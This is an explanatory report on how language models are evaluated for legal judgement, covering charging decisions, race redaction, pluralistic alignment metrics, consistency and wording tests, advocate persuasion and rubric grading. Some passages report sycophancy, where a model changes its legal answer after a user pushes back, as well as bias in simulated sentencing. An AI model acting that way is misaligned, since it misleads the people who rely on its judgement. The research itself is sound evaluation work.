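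Even convictions are limited evidence that charging decisions were right. Guilty pleas account for 94 per cent of state convictions and 97 per cent of federal ones, according to a Supreme Court opinion cited by Pulvino and colleagues. A defendant may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence, so the prosecutor may never have to prove the case. A conviction also does not establish that the prosecution was worthwhile.

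When cases are randomly assigned to prosecutors, as in the Suffolk County study, researchers can estimate the average effect of charging in borderline cases by comparing what later happens to defendants assigned to lenient and strict prosecutors. They still cannot tell what would have happened to a particular defendant if the prosecutor had decided differently.

### Hiding race from the prosecutor

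When nobody can check a charging decision, an office can still control what the prosecutor sees. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police narrative with race, names and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own redaction software, which uses a language model. Prosecutors applied the software to at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It removed everything the law requires from 96.7 per cent of the narratives in their test.

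Other details can still reveal race. Walia and colleagues measured how often a statistical model could tell which of two reports from the same county was about a non-white suspect when the other was about a white suspect. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.82 on the full reports. Redacting only what the law requires would lower this to 0.70, and also redacting locations, hairstyles and eye colour, as the software does, would lower it to 0.63. These figures assume that the redaction misses nothing, and an experienced prosecutor might guess race better or worse than the model.

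None of this shows that the decisions improve. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a randomised trial to test whether the method reduces bias or changes how often prosecutors charge. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a plan to include up to a dozen offices in three states. The trial had ended by September 2026, but Walia and colleagues did not report its results. The law review article *Justice without Sight?* argues that hiding race cannot undo bias in whom the police stop and arrest.

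### Does a charge need an accountable person?

The New Atlantis argues that a model should not make charging decisions even if it passed every planted-flaw test and agreed with a panel of experts on the evidence. The prosecutor in New Mexico put her name to the charge and took responsibility for defending it in court and explaining it on appeal. If she was wrong, others could examine her reasoning and correct it. A model cannot take that responsibility, however accurate it is. The better its memos read, the more easily people will mistake them for a prosecutor's judgement.

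Pulvino and colleagues add a democratic version of the argument. Most American communities elect their local prosecutor and can vote out one whose priorities they dislike. If prosecutors defer to a model, some of their priorities will come from the company that trained it, which voters cannot remove.

One reply is that human charging decisions are hardly transparent either. Pulvino and colleagues acknowledge that the law does not require prosecutors to disclose much of their reasoning, and the essay concedes that none of the New Mexico prosecutor's reasoning appeared in the charging documents. The essay also says any AI system should give the same result whenever the facts and rules are the same, a condition human prosecutors do not meet. Still, a supervisor can ask a prosecutor to explain a charge and hold her to the answer.

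Another reply is that a prosecutor could take a model's advice and still be accountable for the decision, as she would be if a junior colleague had drafted the memo. The essay accepts a limited version of this, in which AI compares cases with the office's approved policy and flags departures for a prosecutor to explain. The danger is that she signs whatever the model recommends. Pulvino and colleagues cite a study in which judges' sentences shifted with a defendant's risk score, even between defendants just above and just below a cutoff. An evaluator could test for this by planting flaws in the model's memo as well as in the police report, and counting how many prosecutors catch them.

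Accountability also does little for a defendant who should not have been charged. If he pleads guilty after an unlawful search, a court might never examine the prosecutor's reasoning, and catching the mistake earlier would have helped him more. That is a good reason to let an accurate model check the law and the evidence, with a prosecutor answerable for the result. It is a much weaker reason to let the model decide whether a $60 theft is worth prosecuting, because a high score on that question would only show that the model matched somebody's priorities.

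## What should a model match when reasonable people disagree?

Suppose 60 per cent of the public think the search in the perfume case was reasonable and 40 per cent think it was unreasonable. A model that always answers "reasonable" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, the highest score possible on this question. But anyone who used its answers to gauge public opinion would conclude that everyone agrees. A model that answers "reasonable" 60 per cent of the time and "unreasonable" 40 per cent of the time matches the split in public opinion exactly, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

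When reasonable people disagree, measuring accuracy against a single label favours a model that misstates how they are divided. An evaluator who cares about that division has to compare the model's answers with the whole distribution of people's answers.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on this problem, give total variation distance as one common measure. For each possible answer, the evaluator takes the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers, ignoring its sign, then adds up the differences and halves the total:

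distance = ½ × Σ |share of people − share of model answers|

The distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match people's. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The model that always answers "reasonable" has a distance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the model that answers 60/40 has a distance of 0.

A poll is only a sample, so even a perfect model will rarely score exactly 0. If the evaluator asks 100 people, a model that matches the whole population's 60/40 split will be about 0.04 away from the poll on average.

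The distance can also be small when a model leaves out an answer entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 among three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose.

The result also depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's distribution. The evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers, which measures what users would read, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, which tests whether it can predict opinion. The two methods can give different results, because a model could correctly estimate a 60/40 split and still answer "reasonable" every time.

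### The Duke study

Patel and colleagues at Duke University compared the distributions of models' and people's answers to their 25 questions about reasonable amounts. About half of the 500 people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount. The researchers asked each of the 26 models for the reasonable amount 20 times per question, which produced up to 520 model answers to compare with about 250 from people. They told the models to give a number without reasoning. The people didn't deliberate for long either, since they averaged less than seven minutes for the whole survey.

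Total variation distance doesn't suit these numerical answers, because it treats 10 days as no closer to 11 than to 90. The researchers instead used three statistical tests designed for numbers. The models and people differed significantly in spread on 20 questions, in overall distribution on 23, and in whether their answers tended to be higher or lower on 19.

Patel and colleagues still conclude that models track human judgements fairly well, because most of the differences were moderate. The number of significant results probably overstates the disagreement. The tests treat all the answers as independent, but 20 answers from one model are more like one opinion repeated than 20 opinions. The paper's claim that the models' typical answer was never "wildly divergent" from people's is harder to accept. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal,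 while the median model answer was 90 days.

The models' answers were usually less varied than people's. Almost all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a tenant's home. Most models said a city could charge $50 for a demonstration permit, while half of the people gave figures at least $75 away from the human median. On a few questions, including immigrant detention, the models varied more than people did.

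The researchers describe the uniform answers as treating a legal standard like a rule, which goes further than the evidence. Each person also gave a single number, so the wider spread in people's answers shows that they disagreed with one another, not that any of them thought the right amount depended on the circumstances. A better test would change the circumstances, for example by adding a burst pipe to the landlord question, and check whether the answer changed. The ban on reasoning also stopped the models from saying that the answer depends on the circumstances. And 24 hours may be a good legal answer, since California presumes that much notice to be reasonable.

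### A lean towards governments and companies?

Patel and colleagues also found that the models were more generous than people to governments and companies on several questions.

| Median answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
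| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Other answers point the opposite way. The models tended to set lower limits than people did on what a city could charge for a demonstration permit and on how many data breaches were tolerable at a technology company. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect such a lean, and without questions chosen in advance, it is easy to notice the examples that fit. At least one difference may come from knowledge of the law. American immigration law normally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and the models' median answer was also 90 days.

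The evidence on demographic groups is weaker. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of people outside each group, but the gaps were small. If you drew one simulated set of answers from people with degrees and one from people without, the graduates' set would be closer to the models' about 57 per cent of the time. The men's set would be closer than the women's 53 per cent of the time. The researchers reported these gaps as highly significant, but they ran the test on thousands of simulated draws from about 250 people, and adding more draws would make almost any gap look significant. When they compared the human groups one question at a time, they found reliable differences in only three of 100 comparisons.

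All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact numbers may differ for current models. The team plans to track how models' answers change over time, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026).

### Three aims for a model

Whether uniform answers are a fault in a model depends on what the model is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model that faces disagreement. The first, "Overton pluralism", is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. The table applies the three aims to whether to charge the woman in the perfume case, assuming that 62 per cent of the public would.

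| Aim | What the model does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Present the range of defensible answers (Overton) | Explains the case for charging and the case against | Check which views the answer covers |
| Represent the population's proportions (distributional) | Recommends a charge in 62% of its answers | Measure the distance from a poll |
| Adopt a stated viewpoint (steerable) | Applies the priorities it has been given | Check the answer against that viewpoint |

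A person who wants advice usually benefits most from seeing the range of reasonable answers. The proportion of people who give each answer is useful to a researcher who wants to predict a survey. Matching those proportions would be a terrible basis for charging decisions, though, because two suspects with identical files could get different recommendations by chance. A prosecutor's office with a written policy would want the model to follow that policy.

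*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first aim, representing the range of views, with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and religion. Each participant answered three questions in their own words and voted on other people's statements. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, treated each group as a viewpoint, and counted the viewpoint as covered by an answer if the group's average rating of that answer was at least 4.

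The models covered 35 to 41 per cent of viewpoints on average. The answers of all eight models combined covered only 69 per cent. These scores give a rare view the same weight as a popular one. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that covered two of them would score 33 per cent, even if 66 per cent of participants held one of those two. The paper therefore also reports scores weighted by popularity.

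A model could improve its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support. If people hold four views and the answer presents three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 75 per cent and its validity is 60 per cent.

In law, popular support is too weak a test of whether an answer is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Many people might believe that police always need a warrant to search a bag, but that belief is false in the perfume case, and an answer that presented it as one side of a debate would mislead the reader. Lawyers would have to decide which positions are defensible before the evaluator measured how well an answer covers them.

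*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of survey and experimental data to test how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers. Its score is based on total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split among the possible answers scores about 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 40.8, while ten models scored below 0, worse than guessing an even split. The models tested are now old. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning time did not help.

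They found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but made them worse on questions where people were divided. This may be because, as in the 60/40 example, rewarding the answer most people prefer makes a model less likely to reproduce the minority's answer.

To test whether a model can represent a group's viewpoint, the evaluator can check whether its answers move closer to what the group really thinks when it is told to answer as a member. Suppose 80 per cent of police officers consider a certain search reasonable. The model calls the search reasonable 60 per cent of the time by default, and 95 per cent of the time when told to answer as a police officer. Its answers have moved 35 percentage points, but their distance from the officers' views has fallen only from 20 points to 15, because the model has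 exaggerated those views. The evaluator should also include questions on which officers and the public agree, where the instruction should change almost nothing.

When the viewpoint is a policy or an ethical theory, the evaluator may not need a survey. Sorensen and colleagues note that a hard moral question can have a single faithful answer once somebody specifies the framework. For example, an office's policy of never charging first offenders for thefts below $100 settles the question about the perfume, so a model told to follow that policy can give a wrong answer.

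### Whose opinion counts

A model can match a population's overall opinion exactly while misrepresenting each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with two groups of equal size, which could be tenants and landlords. Suppose 80 per cent of tenants and 20 per cent of landlords favour a longer notice period. A model that predicts 20 per cent for tenants and 80 per cent for landlords will still correctly put overall support at 50 per cent. Its distance from the population is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

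Scoring each group separately exposes the error but needs many more people. The Duke study had about 22 Asian respondents among those who gave reasonable amounts. If 60 per cent of them chose an answer, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

Sometimes the law specifies which group matters. Under its policy on deceptive advertising, the US Federal Trade Commission considers how a reasonable member of the targeted group would understand an advertising claim. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a television advertisement seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points, and the judge dismissed the lawsuit because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, asks how a judge could know what the teenagers it was aimed at would think. If a similar case arose under the FTC's policy, an evaluator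 should survey teenagers rather than adults in general.

When reasonable people disagree, the evaluator usually has to choose whom to ask and how to combine their opinions. Sorensen and colleagues propose tests that model each member of a chosen jury separately and then combine their ratings by an explicit rule. The choice of rule can determine which answer scores better. Suppose three people rate one answer 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but the second is better if the aim is to avoid leaving anyone badly dissatisfied. Publishing the separate ratings lets readers apply a different rule.

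### A leaderboard for each attorney

Lawyers also disagree about what makes legal work good, even when they agree about the law. In *LegalBench2*, a 2026 proposal for a successor to LegalBench, Guha objects that most legal tests treat answers as either right or wrong and assume that experts agree on which are right. In the new test, several attorneys compare pairs of responses to the same task, in areas such as litigation, contracts and legal aid, and their preferences produce a ranking. Guha also proposes a personalised leaderboard for each attorney. The project seems to have published its design but no results yet.

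Separate leaderboards preserve disagreements that a combined one would hide. Suppose two attorneys prefer model A to model B in 80 per cent of comparisons, and a third prefers B in 90 per cent. Combining their votes gives A a win rate of 57 per cent. This looks like a narrow lead, although each attorney has a strong preference and B is the better choice for the third.

Sometimes no combined ranking makes sense at all. Imagine that three attorneys rank three models as follows:

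| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney 1 | A | B | C |
| Attorney 2 | B | C | A |
| Attorney 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three attorneys prefer model A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their votes would give the three models equal strength, even though each attorney has a clear favourite.

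Getting enough votes from each person is difficult. Estimating one model's win rate against another to within ten points takes about 100 comparisons per attorney, which is more than eight hours' work at five minutes each. Guha therefore also wants to develop model graders that predict an attorney's choices. Those predictions would need to be checked against the attorney's actual choices.

Personal leaderboards also have the weaknesses of preference tests. An example on the project's page, LegalBench V2, compares two summaries of a court decision. The first opens with the main point and explains how far the ruling extends, while the second buries the main point and omits the ruling's limits. A litigator would surely prefer the first, but the vote would not show whether the reason was its better writing or the second summary's legal omission. Responses therefore still need a separate check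 for legal errors, so that the leaderboard ranks only sound ones.

### Opinion and the right answer

All these methods face the objection that opinion doesn't settle what the law requires, let alone what is right. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tug owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most tug owners didn't carry them. In a passage Arbel quotes, Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". A model that matched the tug owners' opinions would have got the case wrong.

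Ordinary people's judgements can also differ systematically from legal doctrine. Arbel repeated three earlier experiments with language models in place of the human participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When judging whether somebody had been negligent, the models, like the people, gave more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits. Textbooks give more weight to costs and benefits. A model's answer can therefore be a good prediction of a jury's reaction but score badly in a law exam.

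Arbel proposes that judges use lay opinion as they use a dictionary, as evidence of common understanding from which they may depart if they give reasons. This seems right where the law depends on ordinary understanding, such as how a customer would read an advertisement. It is much less convincing for rights that protect people from the majority. If 60 per cent of the public think a nervous look justifies a search, that is very weak evidence of whether the officer had reasonable grounds.

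The better answer to the immigrant detention question depends on what the evaluator meant to ask. A model that answered 10 days would match the median person, while one that answered 90 would be far from public opinion but could cite the statute. If the evaluator wanted to know what people consider fair, 10 is better. But if the question was about what the government may legally do, the evaluator should have used an answer key written by a lawyer instead of the survey.

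No statute settles whether 90 days is too long to lock someone up, or whether it is wrong to prosecute a first offender over a bottle of perfume. A poll on the perfume case would still be informative, since a person deciding what to do may want to know that most others disagree. But majorities have approved of serious wrongs, and a model that could only repeat the majority's view would not have helped anyone who doubted it. A model can accurately report that 62 per cent of people would prosecute and then argue that they are mistaken. An evaluator can check the reported figure against a poll but has to judge the argument on its reasons.

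## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

The ten lawyers in the perfume case disagree about whether the guard's remark justified the search, but they would agree about the effect of many changes to the file. If the bottle had cost $65 instead of $60, their answers should stay the same. If the guard had also seen the woman put something in her bag, the case for the search would be stronger. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the original search was lawful can still make these changes and check whether the model responds as it should.

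### The logic of consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gave an early general account of testing a model's answers against each other. Suppose a model gives a football team a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 per cent chance of getting out of its group. A team can't win without getting out of its group, so at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. The evaluator looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, though the evaluator can't tell which.

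This argument assumes that each question has a true answer. If Hart is right about penumbral cases, a model that gives opposite answers to the same hard question may not have been wrong either time, though using it to decide cases would still be unfair.

In one of two legal tests, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects, then altered each suspect's criminal record in ten ways that made it clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5 per cent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

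They also trained a small classifier to predict violations at the European Court of Human Rights, and reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction. When they reworded the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed, compared with 7 per cent of its "violation" predictions. An evaluator who makes only random changes can therefore miss serious faults. Both models are long out of date, but the method works on any model.

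### Asking the same question again

The simplest test of stability is to repeat a question exactly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 questions from decisions of US federal appeal courts in which one judge had dissented. A language model summarised the facts and the best arguments on each side, and changed the names. The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, with randomness set as low as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

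Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A question can count as unstable even if a model rarely changes its answer, so Gemini's figure doesn't mean that it contradicted itself half the time. If a model picks the same winner with a probability of 95 per cent, any two of its answers will differ about 10 per cent of the time. But the question has a 64 per cent chance of counting as unstable after 20 calls, and a 23 per cent chance after five.

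A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. Each model's answers gave different weight to the same considerations from one call to the next. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who lost his job after tossing a coin to settle a custody dispute. The comparison is fair if a model is used to decide cases. A lawyer who only wants advice might find it useful to see a sound argument for each side, but she would have to know to ask more than once.

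More stable models did not agree with the courts more often. Claude 3.5 agreed with the court 52.9 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, which was much less stable, agreed 53.9 per cent of the time. Instability also did not reliably identify the hardest questions. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. But every question had divided a court, so the study could not show whether models are more stable on easy questions.

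Later models seem to answer more consistently, though researchers have measured this in different ways. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 questions from split appeals. Given only the facts and the legal issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 93 per cent, and the small GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, 72 per cent. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models whether arguments were persuasive, and GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three runs 89.8 per cent of the time. These models also have successors, so the figures may not describe the best current ones.

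A model can also repeat its verdict while changing its reasons. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had models check whether texts followed instructions. Their verdicts were more than 99 per cent stable, but the evidence they cited varied widely. In the perfume case, a model might find the search unlawful every time, sometimes because the guard's remark was too vague and sometimes because the officer had no warrant. A test that recorded only the verdict would rate this model as fully consistent.

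### Changing the wording

When Judge Newsom asked a model about "landscaping", he reasoned that models learn from so much everyday English that they can predict how ordinary people use a word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers damage to car "accessories", and an accident damages a navigation device in the car.

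The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine forms. Some forms asked for "yes or no" and others for "no or yes". Some asked whether the model agreed that the loss was covered, and others whether it agreed that the loss was *not* covered. Some offered two lettered options, in either order. A model that understood the dispute should reach the same conclusion every time, even when that means changing its answer from "yes" to "no".

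In the first version of the paper, models reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings less than 1 per cent of the time. Leaving out the four most troublesome wordings raised this to only about a third. One reason is that some models tend to favour a particular word. A model that always answers "yes" will contradict itself when asked whether a loss is covered and then whether it is not covered.

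The effect can be large, as it was for Llama-70B. The researchers compared how often the model found the loss covered when the question used "covered" and when it used "not covered". In the first version of the paper, the gap was 64 percentage points for the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions. A later version gives 44 points for the base model. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the result tries different wordings until the model gives the answer they want.

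They also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey in which about 30 people had judged each dispute. GPT-4 came closest when asked a plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. It identified the majority's view in 83 per cent of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have scored 61 per cent. The 83 per cent slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the same survey answers to set the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered".

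Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a tool of legal interpretation, but that depends on the alternative. If people split 80/20 on a typical dispute, a judge who asked one random person would get the majority's view 80 per cent of the time, slightly less often than from GPT-4. A survey of 30 people would be much more reliable than either.

None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.5, ten pairs of moral scenarios that differed only in wording. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Rewording a scenario is also a milder test than adding "not" to the question.

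Some of the variation between wordings would occur even if the evaluator repeated the same wording. If a model gives the same answer 92 per cent of the time when the question is identical and 85 per cent when the wording changes, only the 7-point difference is due to the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) used this kind of baseline to test 25 models as graders and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks.

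An evaluator should report both how consistently a model answers the same wording of a question and how consistently it answers across different wordings. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. For example, a model that always answers "lawful" to one wording and "unlawful" to another is perfectly repeatable, but its answer depends entirely on the wording.

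### Changing the arguments

A judge should be open to persuasion, but a case shouldn't depend on which side has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis tested how much models' decisions depend on the advocates. They took five recent split decisions from England and Wales, five from Ireland, and five of the American questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had collected. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The judges were twenty combinations of model and reasoning time. Each judge read one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

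The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate had the stronger cases overall. If the judges ignored the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time. But the identity of the advocate affected every judge's decisions.

The table shows, for five of the judges, how often the strongest advocate beat the weakest and how often the result changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. For the last column, each judge first decided a case without arguments, then saw the facts again with only an argument for the opposite result.

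| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed with order | Changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano seems, from the other columns, to have been bad at telling which argument was better, although it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. Reversing the order changed its result 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it had tossed a coin for each decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are more likely to have formed views of their own, since even a one-sided argument seldom persuaded them. The advocates' win rates alone don't show whether a judge has firm views or decides almost at random.

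Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affected the models' answers beyond ordinary instability, because the answers varied much less when the prompt included no arguments. Claude's 97 per cent in that condition means that two of its answers would differ at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the order changed. But a model's answers may vary more when the prompt includes two good arguments. A better baseline would repeat the question with the same arguments in the same order.

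### Better arguments and better rhetoric

An advocate may win by raising a relevant legal point that the other side missed, or by wording the same points more attractively. A judge should respond to the legal point. Some influence from style is harmless, since clear writing can help a judge understand a point, but a bad argument shouldn't win because it is eloquent.

Suttle and Lillis tested the influence of legal content by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. Each then argued against the same model without the summary. The informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent, so legal content seems to matter. But only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment doesn't show how much legal content matters.

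Two law graduates also chose which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (kappa 0.12). Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did. Neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although the models consistently rated it the least persuasive. The models may have been responding to something lawyers don't value, but two graduates who agreed so little are a weak standard for comparison.

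The clearest sign of improper influence comes from a variation on the one-sided test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11 per cent of the time when the opposing argument was part of a fresh question, but 55 per cent of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to Claude's first answer. The same advocate supplied the arguments in both conditions, so their quality does not explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the argument came as a user's reply, 11 per cent of the time compared with 17 per cent for a fresh question.

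A cleaner experiment would set a plain, sound argument against an eloquent, flawed one. In the perfume case, the woman's sound argument would be that the guard's remark gave the officer no reasonable grounds for the search, and her flawed one that he needed a warrant. The prosecutor's sound argument would be that a guard's experience makes the remark worth acting on, and the flawed one that finding the perfume justified the search after the fact. Lawyers would check that the eloquent versions added no legal points.

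The evaluator would run the contest twice, first giving the woman the sound argument and the prosecutor the flawed one, then swapping the arguments. A model that responds to legal content would pick the sound argument both times, while one that responds to rhetoric would pick the eloquent one. If the same party won both times, the model was probably already inclined toward one answer about the search. Repeating this over many cases, with the order of the arguments varied, would show how often each result occurs. Nobody would need to know whether any of the searches was lawful, though lawyers would have to agree on which arguments were flawed.

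### Changing who the parties are

The war crimes experiment varied how sympathetic a defendant seemed. *LLMs on Trial* did something similar on a much larger scale, with 65 details that should make no difference to a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. The researchers changed these details one at a time in files based on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They left out crimes for which a detail could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation may be in a bribery case.

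On average, changing a detail altered the models' output in more than 15 per cent of files. That figure counts any difference, whether a sentence rises by one month or five years. It also includes changes that would have occurred if the researchers had asked the same question again. They therefore tested whether changing a detail made sentences consistently longer or shorter, and in 14 of 15 models they found more such effects than chance would produce. Women generally received shorter sentences when the defendant's sex had an effect, and rural defendants tended to receive longer ones when household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

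Random variation can hide this kind of bias. When the researchers increased the randomness in a model's choice of words, the answers became less consistent, but fewer of the biases were statistically significant. An evaluator who counted only significant biases might conclude that the model had become fairer.

The level of the court had one of the strongest effects. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may use the court's level as a clue to how serious the crime was. That would be sensible when forecasting the sentence, but it would be a fault in a model that is deciding the sentence, since the file already describes the crime.

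Most of the models in these experiments were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* found that newer models' verdicts still varied with demographic details. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.5's score for this variation from 0.20 to 0.10, but the score doesn't show which groups the model treated more harshly.

### A model that always rules for the defendant

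A program that ruled for the defendant in every case would be perfectly consistent. Its ruling would be the same every time, whatever the wording, the advocates or the defendant's sex. It would also pass the bail test, because it would never refuse bail.

To catch such a program, an evaluator needs changes that should alter the answer, such as the flaws that Pulvino and colleagues planted in police reports. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of change in a test of Chinese criminal law. The applicable statutes should change when an intentional act is made negligent, but not when a misleading reference to an irrelevant statute is added.

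GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should have. When its answer should have stayed the same, it listed the same statutes only 6 per cent of the time. The 6 per cent figure probably overstates how fragile the model would be in ordinary use, because the test included deliberate attacks, such as instructions to reach a particular verdict, and counted any difference in the list of statutes as a change. A system that used a logic program to check whether each statute's conditions were met scored 0.84 on the first measure and listed the same statutes 26 per cent of the time on the second.

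When the answer should change, the evaluator has to specify what the new answer should be, or at least the direction in which it should move. A program that listed statutes at random would do well on a test that checked only for a change, because its answer would nearly always change. Specifying the expected change requires some legal knowledge, but much less than writing a full answer key.

On a hard question, a relevant new fact may make a model more likely to give one answer without changing the answer it gives most often, so the evaluator has to ask many times. Suppose a model answers that the perfume search was lawful 14 times out of 20, and 18 times out of 20 after the evaluator adds that the guard saw the woman put something in her bag. The margin of error on that 20-point rise is about 24 points, so the rise could be chance. If the evaluator asked each version 100 times, the margin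 would be about 11 points.

Even a model that responds correctly to every change may set the wrong threshold. One model might accept a nervous look as reasonable grounds for a search, while another might require an eyewitness to a theft. Both could ignore everything irrelevant and become more willing to approve the search as the evidence grew, so no consistency check would show which of them is right about the perfume case.

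## Who can grade legal reasoning reliably?

A model can pass every consistency check and still give bad reasons, so evaluators have to grade the reasons too. They usually do this with a rubric, a written list of criteria that each carry points. Lawyers write the criteria, but a language model often does the grading because lawyers' time is expensive. Bad criteria or a bad grader can make the scores unreliable.

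### A rubric for the perfume memo

Suppose a prosecutor's office wants a memo on whether an officer's search was lawful. Before seeing any memos, a lawyer writes the grading criteria and assigns points to each. The lawyer then tests the criteria on a few samples. The grader marks each criterion separately and adds up the points.

Two memos assess whether a search was lawful. The first recites the rules, calls it "questionable" whether the guard's remark was enough, and concludes that the search was unlawful without explaining why. The second weighs the fact that guards watch shoppers for a living against the facts that nobody saw the woman take anything and that innocent people often look nervous. It gives reasons for concluding that the search was lawful.

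| Criterion | Points | First memo | Second memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that courts must exclude the perfume if the search was unlawful | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies reasonable grounds as the test | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Addresses whether the guard's remark was enough | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concludes that the search was unlawful | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The worse memo wins. The third criterion gives full marks for mentioning the issue, so the first memo loses nothing by failing to resolve it. The fourth takes the side of the seven lawyers who think the search unlawful, and no argument for the other side can earn those points. The lawyer who wrote it may not have noticed that she was taking a side. Both faults disappear if she replaces the last two criteria:

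| Replacement criterion | Points | First memo | Second memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the main facts for and against reasonable grounds | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains why those facts do or do not meet the test | 3 | 0 | 3 |
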